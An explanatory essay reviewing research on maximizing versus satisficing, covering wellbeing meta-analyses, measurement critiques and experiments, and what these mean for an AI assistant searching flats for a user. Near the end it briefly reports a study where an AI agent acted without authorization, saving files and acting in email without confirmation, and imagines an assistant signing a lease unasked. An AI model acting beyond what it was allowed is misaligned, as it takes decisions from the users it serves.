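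The estimates are also imprecise because they come from so few people. After adjustment for grades, subject, university rank and other differences, each extra point on the maximizing scale was associated with $2,630 more in salary. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about $800 to $4,500. After a further adjustment for salary, each extra point was associated with satisfaction 0.43 points lower, with an interval of about 0.14 to 0.72.

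Both groups were fairly content. Even the maximizers averaged two points above the middle of the scale. The satisfaction gap was about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen satisficer would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen maximizer about 59 times in 100. By the same calculation, the maximizer would have the higher salary about 65 times in 100.

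Maximizers did not receive significantly more interviews or offers, so having more offers to choose from does not explain their higher salaries. Part of the salary difference was associated with their greater reliance on outside guidance, including career services, rankings of top companies, family advice and comparison with classmates. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a review of research on choice overload, cites this study for the claim that maximizers make "objectively better decisions". But salary is only a proxy for how good a job is. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure working conditions, coworkers or prospects, so the maximizers may have found better-paid jobs that suited them less well. An assistant that ranked jobs by salary could also lead any user to a better-paid but less suitable job.

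The lower satisfaction went together with two habits. Maximizers more often fantasized about jobs quite different from the ones they were pursuing, averaging 5.17 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.02 for satisficers. They also more often wished they had pursued more options, at 5.09 compared with 4.52. When Iyengar and colleagues controlled for both habits, the link between maximizing and satisfaction was half as large and no longer statistically significant. However, wishing for more options is hard to separate from the dissatisfaction it is meant to explain, because the students reported both in the same survey and wishing one had looked further is close to being dissatisfied with what one found.

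Both habits are distinct from searching a lot. At universities outside the top 15, the median maximizer planned 20 applications and the median satisficer 10, while at the top universities both planned 30. The number of planned applications helped explain maximizers' negative feelings in February, midway through the search. But if their low satisfaction in May came from dwelling on jobs they didn't have, an assistant that filled in the applications would save the graduates work without necessarily making them happier with the result.

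### The pooled results

Researchers have since published many more studies of this kind. The largest synthesis, *The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2022), combined 683 results from 108 papers, covering 47,245 people, and concluded that maximizers do have lower wellbeing.

An earlier version gives a clearer idea of how much lower. Belli (2018), in *Going to Extremes*, a doctoral thesis, pooled 197 results from 57 articles and treated positive and negative wellbeing separately. Positive wellbeing includes happiness, life satisfaction and optimism, and negative wellbeing includes regret, anxiety and depression. The thesis figures are:

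| Type of wellbeing | Results pooled | Correlation with maximizing | 95% confidence interval | Likely range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 114 | −0.10 | −0.15 to −0.05 | −0.47 to 0.27 |
| Negative | 83 | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.57 | 0.06 to 0.90 |

Both correlations are corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires, which pulls correlations towards zero. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1. For example, it changes the happiness correlation in the first Swarthmore group from −0.21 to −0.27. The thesis figures therefore estimate how closely the underlying traits are related, and the correlations between actual questionnaire scores would usually be weaker.

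A correlation of −0.10 is very small. By the median split used earlier, 53 of every 100 high maximizers would be in the half with less positive wellbeing, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. An assistant's designers could infer almost nothing about a particular user's happiness from knowing that the user likes to have the best.

The correlation with negative wellbeing is much larger, at 0.48, which puts 66 of every 100 high maximizers in the worse half. But 53 of the 83 results behind it measure regret. In the thesis, other things being equal, the correlation with regret was 0.15 higher than the correlation with clinical problems such as depression and anxiety, and 0.26 higher than the one with negative feelings in general. The 0.48 therefore mostly shows that people who want the best tend to regret their choices, and doesn't measure how strongly maximizing is linked to depression.

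The last column of the table estimates how much the true correlation varies between kinds of study. For positive wellbeing, the range includes zero and extends well above it, so in some settings maximizers are probably happier than satisficers.

The small average correlation may also be slightly exaggerated. Belli ruled out publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, because the results were spread fairly evenly around the average. But correlations with positive wellbeing were 0.10 more negative in published studies than in otherwise similar unpublished ones, a gap as large as the average correlation. The thesis also gives the graduates' job satisfaction result too much weight, because it treats all 548 students as having reported it. That result is only one of 114 entries, though, so it can hardly change the average.

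### Where the link weakens or reverses

The choice of questionnaire affected the results most. Some researchers use a scale that measures only high standards, with statements such as "No matter what it takes, I always try to choose the best thing". With the original Maximization Scale, the baseline correlations in Belli's analysis were −0.08 with positive wellbeing and 0.38 with negative wellbeing. With the standards-only scale and everything else held fixed, they were 0.22 and 0.04. People who simply want the best seem to feel at least as well as others.

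Shim, Shin and Lee (2024), in *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making*, report that Belli and colleagues found a negative link between searching through alternatives and wellbeing, and a weaker, sometimes positive link between the goal of choosing the best and wellbeing. *Too Many Doors, and Too Few*, a study of career decisions among young Chinese adults, likewise attributes most of maximizing's link with regret and dissatisfaction to exhaustive searching.

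This distinction is encouraging for a user with high standards whose assistant does the searching. How much the assistant would help is less clear, because the statements about searching measure restlessness as well as effort. Someone who changes the radio station during a song they like might still wonder about other songs if a machine did the tuning.

Shim and colleagues' own results were the opposite. In their survey of 264 unmarried, working South Koreans in their thirties and forties, people who searched more through alternatives were slightly more satisfied with life, with correlations of 0.23 for searching in relationships and 0.15 for searching in careers. In their statistical model, looking for meaning in life and finding it mediated the link. They suggest that people who kept searching may have been holding to their own standards despite social pressure to settle down. One survey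 can't confirm that explanation, but both correlations fall within the range that the thesis estimated for positive wellbeing.

The results also depend on the kind of wellbeing measured. Psychologists distinguish hedonic wellbeing, which is about feeling good and being satisfied, from eudaimonic wellbeing, which is about meaning and self-fulfilment. In the thesis, maximizing had correlations of −0.08 with happiness and −0.09 with satisfaction, but 0.11 with eudaimonic wellbeing. Belli suggests that striving for the best can be fulfilling in itself. The positive figure comes from only six results and about 1,500 people, although Shim and colleagues report that the larger analysis also found less harm to eudaimonic wellbeing. A person who enjoys searching for the right flat could lose something if an assistant did the searching, even if it found a very good one.

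Belli and colleagues expected maximizers to fare better when they could concentrate on the process of choosing instead of its outcome, and when the choice was less complex. The results matched their expectations for every factor they tested that concerned process and outcome, but for only some that concerned complexity. In the earlier thesis, Belli used national income per person as a rough measure of how much choice people have, and found no sign that maximizers fare worse in richer countries. This casts doubt on the simple account that maximizers suffer because modern life offers too many options.

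The studies of consumer decisions come closest to what a shopping assistant does. *Unpacking maximizing in consumer choices* (Shamim and Mohan, 2025) reviewed 99 studies published between 2002 and 2023, most of them Western, and found that maximizing often leads to regret after a purchase and to less loyalty, depending on how complex the task is and who is choosing. In the thesis, regret and other negative feelings were less closely tied to maximizing in consumer decisions than in areas such as careers and relationships. The correlation was 0.22 lower, an estimate based on six results from 727 people. The thesis found no such difference for positive wellbeing.

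Belli attributes the milder results for shopping to the fact that shoppers can usually return what they buy. But Schwartz and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologists Gilbert and Ebert that make this doubtful. People strongly preferred to be able to change their minds, but were less satisfied with their choices when they could. If Belli is right, the milder results would apply to an assistant that buys headphones but not to one that finds a flat, because a tenant can't return a flat after signing a year's lease.

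## Whether seeking the best causes the lower wellbeing

None of these correlations shows that seeking the best makes people unhappy. Unhappy people may search more because they are dissatisfied with what they have, or an anxious temperament may cause both the searching and the unhappiness. The questionnaire could also create some of the link if it counts signs of unhappiness as signs of maximizing. An assistant that stops at good enough can protect a user's wellbeing only if something about seeking the best lowers it.

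### Signs of unhappiness in the score

Agreeing with the statement "I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend" raises a person's score on the Maximization Scale. Two people could want the best equally strongly and search equally hard, but differ in how difficult they find choosing. If one gives a 1 to each of the four statements about difficulty, the other gives each a 7, and they answer the other nine statements alike, their average scores differ by 24/13, or about 1.8 points on the seven-point scale. Trouble making decisions is a common symptom of depression, so the person with the higher score is also more likely to be depressed. A researcher would record an unhappy maximizer and a happier satisficer, although both seek the best equally.

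This could produce a correlation as large as the one psychologists found. Suppose that standards, searching and difficulty are unrelated to one another, vary equally and count equally towards the total. If only difficulty is linked to happiness, with a correlation of −0.4, the total score will have a correlation with happiness of

−0.4/√3 ≈ −0.23.

Schwartz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between maximizing and wellbeing in their combined samples. Difficulty deciding may not explain the whole result, because the parts of the scale overlap in practice and some studies also link searching for alternatives to lower wellbeing.

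In *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a scale without the statements about difficulty. They kept three of the original statements and added six, including "I never settle" and "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes". They gave both scales to 191 students, along with questionnaires about personality and life satisfaction. They also asked how long the students had taken to choose a college, and how many cars and flats they had looked at before picking one. The table gives each scale's correlations with the other measures, including neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood.

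| Measure | Maximization Scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Avoiding decisions | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Searching in past decisions | 0.08 | 0.21 |

On the new scale, people who wanted the best were about as satisfied with life as anyone else, though they still felt more regret. Among 191 students, the correlation between wanting the best and life satisfaction was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.18. A weak negative link is therefore still possible, but one as strong as −0.24 is unlikely. The new scale was also better than the old one at predicting how much people said they searched.

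These results also suggest that wanting the best doesn't make people indecisive, and so doesn't make them unhappy in that way. Students who scored high on the new scale were neither more indecisive nor less satisfied than other students, although a benefit of high standards could have hidden some harm to satisfaction.

### The goal and the strategy

Schwartz, who led the work on the original scale, later agreed that it should not include difficulty. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reviewed 11 published scales and found that researchers disagreed even about which traits to include. One scale counts regret as part of maximizing, so the people it identifies as maximizers will almost certainly be regretful. Cheek and Schwartz treat regret and difficulty as possible causes or results of maximizing. They define maximizing as the goal of choosing the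 best, combined with the strategy of searching through alternatives and comparing them.

On this definition, someone who buys whatever *Consumer Reports* rates highest is not a maximizer, because they have the goal without the strategy. High standards don't make someone a maximizer either. Cheek and Schwartz imagine two people selling similar houses: a satisficer who will take any offer of at least $500,000, and a maximizer who wants the highest offer they can get. If the best offer for each is $475,000, the maximizer sells and the satisficer takes the house off the market.

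Even the new scale by Diab and colleagues mixes the goal of getting the best with the strategy of searching through the options, since it includes the statement "I am uncomfortable making decisions before I know all of my options". Cheek and Schwartz prefer a later version that drops this statement and a similar one. They are less satisfied with the existing measures of searching, and recommend one only tentatively.

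Measures of satisficing can have the opposite fault and count a calm outlook as satisficing. People who score high on the satisficing scale of the Maximization Inventory, a 2012 questionnaire, tend to be happier and more optimistic. But the scale includes statements such as "I accept that life often has uncertainty" and "Good things can happen even when things don't go right at first". A person could agree with both and still view fifty flats to find the best one. The correlation may only mean that people with a calm outlook are happier, and an assistant can't give a user that outlook by ending a search early.

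Kim and Miller (2017), in *Vulnerable maximizers*, tested how the different parts of maximizing affect people's reactions to bad news about a choice. In their first study, 99 people chose one of six similarly attractive computer mice and rated how much they liked it before and after reading a negative review. The drop in liking had a statistically significant correlation with scores on the difficulty statements (0.25), but not with scores on searching (0.11) or high standards (0.02).

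In a later study, Kim and Miller measured the goal, the strategy and the difficulty of the choice separately. Liking fell by 2.65 points on a nine-point scale among people who had found the choice relatively hard, and by 1.34 among the others. The goal and the strategy made no significant difference. The researchers didn't make the choice harder for some people than for others, so a lack of confidence could explain both the difficulty and the reaction to the review. Still, the results give little reason to think that wanting the best caused the drop.

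### Experiments with the goal

Experimenters can put people in a frame of mind similar to a lifelong habit of maximizing for a few minutes, though they can't give them the habit itself. *The Maximizing Mind-Set* (Ma and Roese, 2014) reports a series of experiments that did this. *The Impact of a Maximizing Mindset on Regret and the Omission Bias* (Schnieder, 2017), a master's thesis at Leiden University, describes a version of their method. One group answers questions such as which of five countries is the best to visit, while a control group picks the countries that would be acceptable.

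In one of Ma and Roese's experiments, participants then played five rounds of a shopping game. In each round they had a short time to pick the best value from three offers for a product such as milk. The researchers revealed the best offer after each choice and promised a bonus for finding it in all five rounds. Participants in the maximizing frame of mind found more of the best offers but reported more regret, even after the researchers controlled for how many they had found.

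Across their experiments, Ma and Roese found that this frame of mind also made people more dissatisfied and more likely to return or switch products, but only when they learned that they had not got the best. Schwartz and colleagues expected maximizers to react this way in their bargaining game but found no clear sign of it. The disappointment may not have to be about the product. A University of Chicago news release, *Are you a high achiever?* (2014), describes an experiment in which people who received poor test results regretted their choice of backpack more than people who scored in the top 10%.

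These experiments avoid two problems with the questionnaire studies. Random assignment should make unhappy or neurotic people about equally common in both groups, and the researchers didn't have to rely on a maximizing score that includes difficulty choosing. But regret over a carton of milk is a small part of wellbeing, and a few minutes in a maximizing mindset may not have the same effects as years of wanting the best.

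Schnieder's own experiment did not find the effect on regret. He recruited 152 people online, put 72 of them in the maximizing frame of mind, and told everyone after every choice that they had missed the best offer. On a scale from 0 to 10, regret averaged 5.88 in the maximizing group and 5.46 in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 1.3, which is compatible with no effect or a moderate one.

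The failed replication also differed from the original in ways that may have mattered. Participants received a fixed payment of £0.59, so they had no financial reason to find the best offer. The offers they chose between were also equally good. One set offered three cartons of milk for £3.74, three for the price of two at £1.87 each, or three at £1.78 each with 30% off, which all come to £3.74. Someone who did the sum would have had no reason to regret their choice. The failure weakens the case for the effect somewhat, but an exact repetition with a larger sample would be a much better test.

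### Meeting a modest standard

If aiming for the best leads to disappointment, people might avoid disappointment by aiming lower. In *Attaining Satisfaction*, Cho and Johar (2011) tested whether meeting a low target leaves people as satisfied as meeting a high one. In their first experiment, 134 students imagined investing $5,400 in a foreign stock market, where they could expect to earn between 6% and 20% in a month. Each student picked a return that would satisfy them and then chose three stocks. Cho and Johar later told every student that their stocks had earned almost exactly the return they had picked.

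To encourage lower targets, the researchers told some students they would invest every month. Their main comparison uses the 77 students whose targets were as expected, at or below 14% for those expecting to invest repeatedly and above 14% for the rest. The table shows average satisfaction on a nine-point scale.

| What students heard about their result | Low target | High target |
|---|---|---|
| The return only | 6.53 | 7.85 |
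| The return and the target they had set | 7.46 | 7.72 |
| The return and the possible range | 6.98 | 8.57 |

Students who were told only their return were less satisfied if they had aimed low, even though they got the return they had said would satisfy them. Reminding them of their target raised their satisfaction by almost a point and almost eliminated the difference. Cho and Johar conclude that people tend to compare a result with the best one possible unless something reminds them of their own standard.

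Leaving out 57 students could have distorted the comparison between low and high targets, but Cho and Johar report the same pattern when they include everyone. Students with low targets also earned less, which could explain some of their lower satisfaction. Lower earnings can't explain why a reminder helped, because the reminder didn't change what students had earned. Cho and Johar also say they replicated the results with a fixed return of 16%, varying only whether students believed it was high or low, but they don't report that experiment in detail.

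Cho and Johar's second experiment used word puzzles and analyzed data from 177 people. Before telling participants their results, they had half of them read that intelligence is fixed and half that it can improve. Among people who read that it is fixed and then heard only their result, those who had met a low target rated their satisfaction at 3.99, compared with 6.97 for those who had met a high one. Among those who read that it can improve, the ratings were 5.40 and 5.89, too close to show a clear difference. They suggest that people compare themselves less with the best possible result when they think they may reach it later.

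These experiments varied people's targets, not how long they searched or whether they were habitual maximizers. Even so, they count against the idea that a low standard is enough to protect people. A user who asks for a flat scoring 80 and gets an 82 may still compare it with the 98 they imagine exists. Stopping the search at 82 may not prevent that, but telling them that the flat meets everything they asked for might.

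Doing better than expected may protect maximizers less from regret. In the experiments in *Investor regret* (Huang and Zeelenberg, 2012), it generally stopped people from regretting the investment they had passed up, but maximizers still took that investment into account. When the researchers prompted people to compare the two investments, they could feel regret even after doing better than expected.

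### Unhappiness and temperament as causes

The experiments support an effect of wanting the best on momentary regret. They don't explain why maximizers are less satisfied with life, and neuroticism may account for part of that. An anxious person might check more options for fear of missing something and also be less happy for reasons that have nothing to do with choosing. The correlations from Diab and colleagues allow a rough test. If *x* is the maximizing score, *y* is life satisfaction and *z* is neuroticism, the correlation that remains between *x* and *y* after controlling for *z* is

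(*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub>*r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)).

In the sample of 191 people, neuroticism had a correlation of −0.58 with life satisfaction. Controlling for it reduces the correlation between the original scale and life satisfaction from −0.24 to about −0.13, which is no longer statistically significant. But this may remove too much, because the neuroticism questionnaire includes statements such as "I often feel blue", which partly measure the unhappiness that the researchers are trying to explain.

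Neuroticism does not seem to explain the link between wanting the best and regret. It had almost no correlation with the new scale, and controlling for it changed that scale's correlation with regret from 0.27 to about 0.30.

It is harder to tell whether unhappiness leads to maximizing. Someone unhappy in their job has a good reason to look for another, and that search would count as maximizing on a questionnaire. Happiness might also lead people to want the best. Cheek and Schwartz suggest that optimists and people with high self-esteem may feel they deserve it. If so, their cheerfulness could hide some harm from wanting the best, and the near-zero correlation between the newer scale and life satisfaction would understate that harm.

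Following people over time can help show whether maximizing lowers wellbeing, but only if researchers account for how happy people were at the start. *Choosing to be happy?* reports surveys of a large national sample in which older adults were less likely than younger ones to say they maximize. This difference was associated with older adults' better emotional wellbeing two years later, even after the researchers controlled for demographic characteristics and negative life events. The researchers suggest that older people may be choosing in ways that make them happier.

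Those controls don't rule out that people who were already happier maximized less. Suppose maximizing correlates at −0.25 with wellbeing today, and wellbeing today correlates at 0.6 with wellbeing in two years. Maximizing would then correlate at about −0.15 with later wellbeing even if it had no effect, because happy people tend to stay happy. The study of graduates has a similar weakness. Iyengar and colleagues measured maximizing months before the students rated their jobs, so dissatisfaction with the job can't have raised the maximizing scores. But a student who was already gloomy in November might have scored high on maximizing then and disliked any job by May.

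### Whether searching does the harm

Searching for the best could make maximizers unhappy even if wanting it does little harm apart from the regret. Cheek and Schwartz describe an analysis by Nenkov and colleagues of more than 5,000 people who had completed the original scale. People who searched more reported more regret and less satisfaction with life. Those who had more difficulty making decisions reported the same, along with more depression. High standards were associated with more regret, but not with depression, happiness or life satisfaction.

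However, the result depends on how searching is measured. The short scale from that analysis has only two statements about searching, the one about radio stations and another about looking out for a better job even when satisfied with the current one. Both describe people who keep looking after they have found something they like. The search scale of the Maximization Inventory measures thoroughness, with statements such as "I take time to read the whole menu when dining out", and scores on it were unrelated to happiness. People may be able to compare options carefully without harm if they can stop thinking about them afterwards.

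An experiment by Kmett, Arkes and Jones, which Diab and colleagues describe, also suggests that careful comparison can help. Some students finishing high school used a decision aid that made them carefully consider the features of different colleges. They were more satisfied with the college they chose than students in a control group.

Searching for the best may also lower wellbeing because it brings more bad news. Cheek and Schwartz cite Polman's finding that maximizers get more good outcomes than satisficers but also more bad ones, and bad outcomes tend to affect people's feelings more strongly than good ones. If one job application in ten succeeds, ten applications bring on average one offer and nine rejections, while 20 bring two offers and 18 rejections. If an assistant filled in the forms, the user would still receive the rejections.

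The harm also seems to vary between countries. In *The tyranny of choice*, Roets, Schwartz and Guan (2012) surveyed 307 Americans, 263 people in Belgium and the Netherlands, and 218 people in mainland China. They combined five questionnaires into one measure of wellbeing. The table shows how much wellbeing changed, roughly in standard deviations, with each extra point on a six-point scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

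| Part of maximizing | United States | Belgium and the Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | −0.29* | −0.47* | −0.07 |
| Difficulty | −0.32* | −0.39* | −0.15* |
| High standards | 0.01 | −0.23* | 0.03 |

The European results count against the view that only searching does harm, because people there with high standards also reported lower wellbeing. Among Americans, high standards had almost no overall relationship with wellbeing, apparently because two opposite links of about the same size offset each other. High standards went with more regret, and through it with lower wellbeing, but they were also separately linked to higher wellbeing. A scale can therefore show no overall relationship with wellbeing even if wanting the best does harm.

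Maximizers in all three samples reported more regret, and the link was about equally strong in each. But regret went with much lower wellbeing in the two Western samples and only slightly lower wellbeing in China. Roets and colleagues suggest that regret hurts more where people have many choices and see choosing well as the way to be happy. They didn't measure how much choice people had or whether they held this view. They also recruited the Americans from an online pool but the others through students' and parents' contacts. Belli found that maximizers fare no worse in richer countries, which also fits poorly with an explanation based on the amount of choice.

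Elsewhere in Asia, people who search more for the best option have reported higher wellbeing, as in the South Korean survey by Shim and colleagues. They attribute the link to a search for meaning. But they surveyed everyone only once, so the link may instead arise because people who already found life meaningful were more willing to keep looking for the right partner or job.

In *Maximizing tendency and meaning in life* (2025), Ma, Deng and colleagues surveyed 1,288 Chinese and 1,008 American participants and found that maximizers in both countries reported more meaning in life. They used network analysis to map how closely the parts of the two traits are connected. In the Chinese network, meaning was more strongly connected to the goal of getting the best, while in the American network both the goal and the strategy were central. Shim and colleagues also describe a 2023 Chinese study in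 which maximizing predicted more meaning in life in surveys, over time and in experiments. These results fit Belli's suggestion that striving for the best can be fulfilling in itself.

It is unclear whether a long search itself lowers wellbeing, because people in the surveys chose how much to search. Someone who visits fifty flats may differ from someone who visits five in temperament, in how much they dislike their present home, or in how many flats they can afford. An experiment could separate the effect of searching from these differences by randomly assigning people a short or a long search that ends with the same flat, and asking a year later how they like living there. If an assistant searched for some of them, the experiment could also show whether any harm comes from doing the search or from knowing what else was available.

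## What changes when an assistant does the searching

People who do their own searching examine the options, see what they are turning down and decide when to stop. An assistant can take over some of this work, so how far the studies of maximizers apply depends on what the user still sees and does.

An assistant for the flat search can be designed in three main ways. It can examine 50 flats and show only the best, examine 50 and show the top ten, or stop at the first flat that meets the user's threshold and show that one. The table gives the likely effect of each design on four burdens of choosing.

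| Burden | Examines 50, shows the best | Examines 50, shows ten | Stops at good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Mostly gone | The user still compares ten flats | Mostly gone |
| Dwelling on rejected flats | Only imagined ones remain | Nine close rivals stay in view | Only imagined ones remain |
| Regret on finding a better flat later | Unlikely | Unlikely | More likely |
| Self-blame | For trusting the assistant | For picking the wrong flat | For trusting the assistant or asking for too little |

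These are predictions, because a limited search found no experiment comparing users' satisfaction or wellbeing when an assistant stops at a good enough option and when it maximizes. The closest evidence comes from studies of people choosing for themselves and from simpler experiments with AI.

A user who sees only one flat can't tell whether the assistant examined five or fifty. An assistant that maximizes therefore saves them as much work as one that stops early. With either assistant, the user can still dwell on flats they have never seen, as the less satisfied graduates dwelt on jobs they had never pursued.

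### Satisfaction with less searching

People seem to like handing over the work of searching. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, Khodakov gave 14 students a chatbot that could search the web and another 14 a conventional search engine. The students had ten minutes to identify the winner of a thesis prize and find the winner's work, and another ten to name the diseases of apples in photographs.

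| Result | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the prize search, out of 7 | 4.30 | 3.43 |
| Satisfaction with the apple search, out of 7 | 5.14 | 3.34 |
| Pages visited in the prize search | 3.9 | 23.3 |
| Pages visited in the apple search | 3.5 | 16.4 |
| Correct answers, out of 56 | 4 | 1 |

The chatbot users were clearly more satisfied, although nearly all their answers were wrong. They rated the search before learning whether they had succeeded, so the ratings measure how pleasant the search was, not the quality of its result. The chatbot also had an advantage in the apple task because the search engine couldn't search by image.

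Khodakov also measured how strongly each student wanted the best and how thoroughly they usually compared options. Wanting the best made no clear difference to the chatbot's advantage, but the advantage was large among less thorough students and not statistically significant among the most thorough. Khodakov suggests that thorough people value seeing the alternatives. But satisfaction with the chatbot hardly varied with thoroughness, so the gap seems to have narrowed because thorough students minded the search engine less. With only 28 students, this pattern could be due to chance.

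The same thesis describes an earlier experiment in which people using a language model took about half as long as people using a search engine. When the model was wrong, its users' accuracy fell to 47%, while the search engine's users stayed above 92%. The model's users were still more satisfied than the search engine's users. In a follow-up, showing people how confident the model was in its answer made them much more accurate, and they remained satisfied. Developers therefore can't judge a stopping rule by asking users how they liked the search, since users may be happy with a result before they discover its faults.

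### How many results to show

An assistant that shows many results saves the user the work of finding options but not of choosing among them. Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for the bad effects of having too many options, such as putting off the decision or regretting it. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* describes a supermarket experiment in which 60% of passers-by stopped at a table with 24 jams and 40% stopped at a table with six. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Overall, about 2% of the people who passed the larger display bought jam, and 12% of those who passed the smaller one did.

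Later research found that choice overload occurs only under certain conditions. In one experiment, it appeared when people chose among 24 unbranded mobile phones but not when the same phones carried familiar brand names. Sorting a large set into categories reduces it, even if the categories are just labelled A and B. The evidence from recommender systems, which pick out items a user might like, is mixed. Khodakov cites an experiment in which larger sets of attractive recommendations made choosing harder but did not necessarily make people happier with their choice. Khodakov also cites an online shopping study that found no link between the number of options and satisfaction.

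A good assistant may produce the kind of list that is hardest to choose from. According to the choice overload review, adding attractive options made people less satisfied and less likely to decide, while adding unattractive ones had the opposite effect. Someone scrolling through 50 ordinary flat listings can dismiss most of them at a glance. If the assistant has already removed the easy ones to dismiss, the user must choose among ten flats with expected scores from 98 to 80, each about two points below the one before.

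A list still has an advantage if the user notices things the assistant missed. Suppose the top flats score 98, 96, 94 and so on, but details the assistant missed, such as street noise or natural light, shift each flat's true value by up to ten points in either direction, with every amount equally likely. The user sees these details when reading a listing, and reading each listing after the first takes attention worth half a point. The table shows the user's average gain over taking the top flat unseen.

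| Flats shown | Gain from choosing | Attention spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 4.5 | −0.8 |

Under these assumptions, it is best for the assistant to show three flats. If it showed ten, the user would have done better to accept the first one. The list should be longer if the assistant's scores have larger errors, and shorter if the user feels regret over the rejected flats. If the scores were perfect, the assistant should show only one flat.

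Showing several flats together may also give the user something realistic to compare each one with. The choice overload review reports that people are more satisfied when they see options together than one after another, probably because they compare them with each other instead of with an imagined ideal. This counts against showing a single flat, whether the assistant examined five or fifty. An assistant that stops at good enough could get the same benefit by continuing until it has found three flats that meet the threshold. With a threshold of 80, it would examine 15 flats on average.

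How an assistant describes the options also matters, especially for people who struggle to choose. *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations* (2018) examined how people use summaries of other customers' ratings to choose among recommended items. Those who found decisions difficult relied heavily on the average rating and paid little attention to how many people had rated the item. Such a user might choose a flat with a perfect rating from two tenants over one that 200 tenants rated almost as highly. If the assistant puts its own score beside each flat, they may just take the highest-scoring one, in which case the list gives them more to read without correcting any of the assistant's mistakes.

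### Regret over a delegated choice

Stopping early makes it more likely that a user will later come across something better. Suppose that after signing the lease they see ten other listings at random. If the assistant took the best of 50 flats, the chance that at least one of the ten scores higher is 10/60, or about 17%. If it took the first flat scoring at least 80, the chance is

1 − (1/0.2) ∫ *s*<sup>10</sup> d*s* ≈ 58%,

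where *s* is the chosen flat's score divided by 100 and the integral runs from 0.8 to 1.

This matters most for a user who wants the best, because Ma and Roese found that people in a maximizing frame of mind became more dissatisfied only when they learned they had missed the best. If the assistant searches out of sight, stopping early saves such a user no work and makes them over three times as likely to learn that they missed it. A user who only wanted an 80 has less reason to mind. The effect on regret therefore depends heavily on whether the assistant has understood the user's aspiration level.

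Users can also regret delegating a task for reasons unrelated to the quality of the result. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports a study in which 20 participants used a general-purpose AI agent for five tasks, including email and planning. They generally rated its results as successful but were uncomfortable that it had acted without authorization. All 20 considered the lack of a confirmation step the riskiest part of the email task, and several were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their files. The study calls this "delegation regret". An assistant that signed a lease without asking could cause it, even if the flat was very good and the search had been long.

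People may be happier with a choice when they feel that they made it. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) describes two field experiments and several laboratory studies by the marketing professor Guiyang Xiong and three colleagues. Consumers who felt that AI was assisting them rather than deciding for them were more likely to buy and less likely to return what they bought. Fewer returns suggest less regret, although some people may keep a purchase they regret because returning it takes effort.

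Even small choices can help. The choice overload review describes an experiment in which children played a computer game that taught arithmetic. Those who could choose incidental features, such as the name of their spaceship, were more motivated and learned more than those who couldn't. An assistant that has settled on one flat could similarly let the user decide when to view it or which questions to ask the landlord. Nobody seems to have tested whether choices like these make people more content with a flat an assistant picked.

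### Who lets AI choose

People who want the best have reasons both to use an assistant and to resent it. In *Embracing AI Advisors for Making (Complex) Financial Decisions*, Silber, Hoffmann and Belli put people in a maximizing frame of mind and measured how willing they were to let an AI adviser help build a retirement portfolio. Maximizing led participants to see algorithms as more effective, which reduced their aversion to algorithms and made them more willing to use the adviser.

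*Maximizers' Reactance to Algorithm-Recommended Options* (2023) seems to point the other way. In a survey of 151 people, those who more strongly wanted the best also felt more restricted by algorithmic recommendations, with a correlation of 0.26. People who felt more restricted also tended to prefer making their own choices. Psychologists call resentment of such restriction "reactance".

However, the survey doesn't show that maximizers avoided algorithms overall. Through reactance, each extra point on the maximizing scale was associated with a 0.13-point stronger preference for choosing alone. With reactance held fixed, each extra point was associated with a 0.14-point weaker preference, though this figure could easily be due to chance. The two add up to about zero. People who want the best may dislike being steered but still think the algorithm is useful, which would fit the results for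 retirement portfolios.

A second study, of 100 people, suggests that the purpose of the choice matters. Participants imagined browsing a cheese website either to find a cheese they would really like or to learn about cheese. Maximizers showed more reactance to AI recommendations only when looking for a cheese they would like. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, so the study needs repeating. If the result holds, a maximizer might welcome an assistant that picks an insurance policy but resent one that picks the paintings for their living room. Choosing a flat involves both practical needs and taste, so the same user might welcome help comparing rents and commutes but want to judge the rooms alone.

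Other people prefer that someone else decide. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could reveal ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong. People with a strong tendency to leave decisions to others looked at the verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a weak tendency. Those with a strong tendency also reported relying on the AI more and spent less time on its explanations.

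These differences are small. Each extra point on the 12-point scale for leaving decisions to others was associated with spending 0.4 seconds less on an explanation, out of an average of 14. The link between leaving decisions to others and looking at the verdict fell just short of significance after the researchers accounted for age, education and other characteristics. Mei and colleagues conclude that people who leave decisions to others are more open to misinformation, but accuracy did not differ significantly between decision styles. They didn't measure maximizing, but they cite Jugovac and colleagues (2018), who found no difference in how maximizers and satisficers used AI recommendations.

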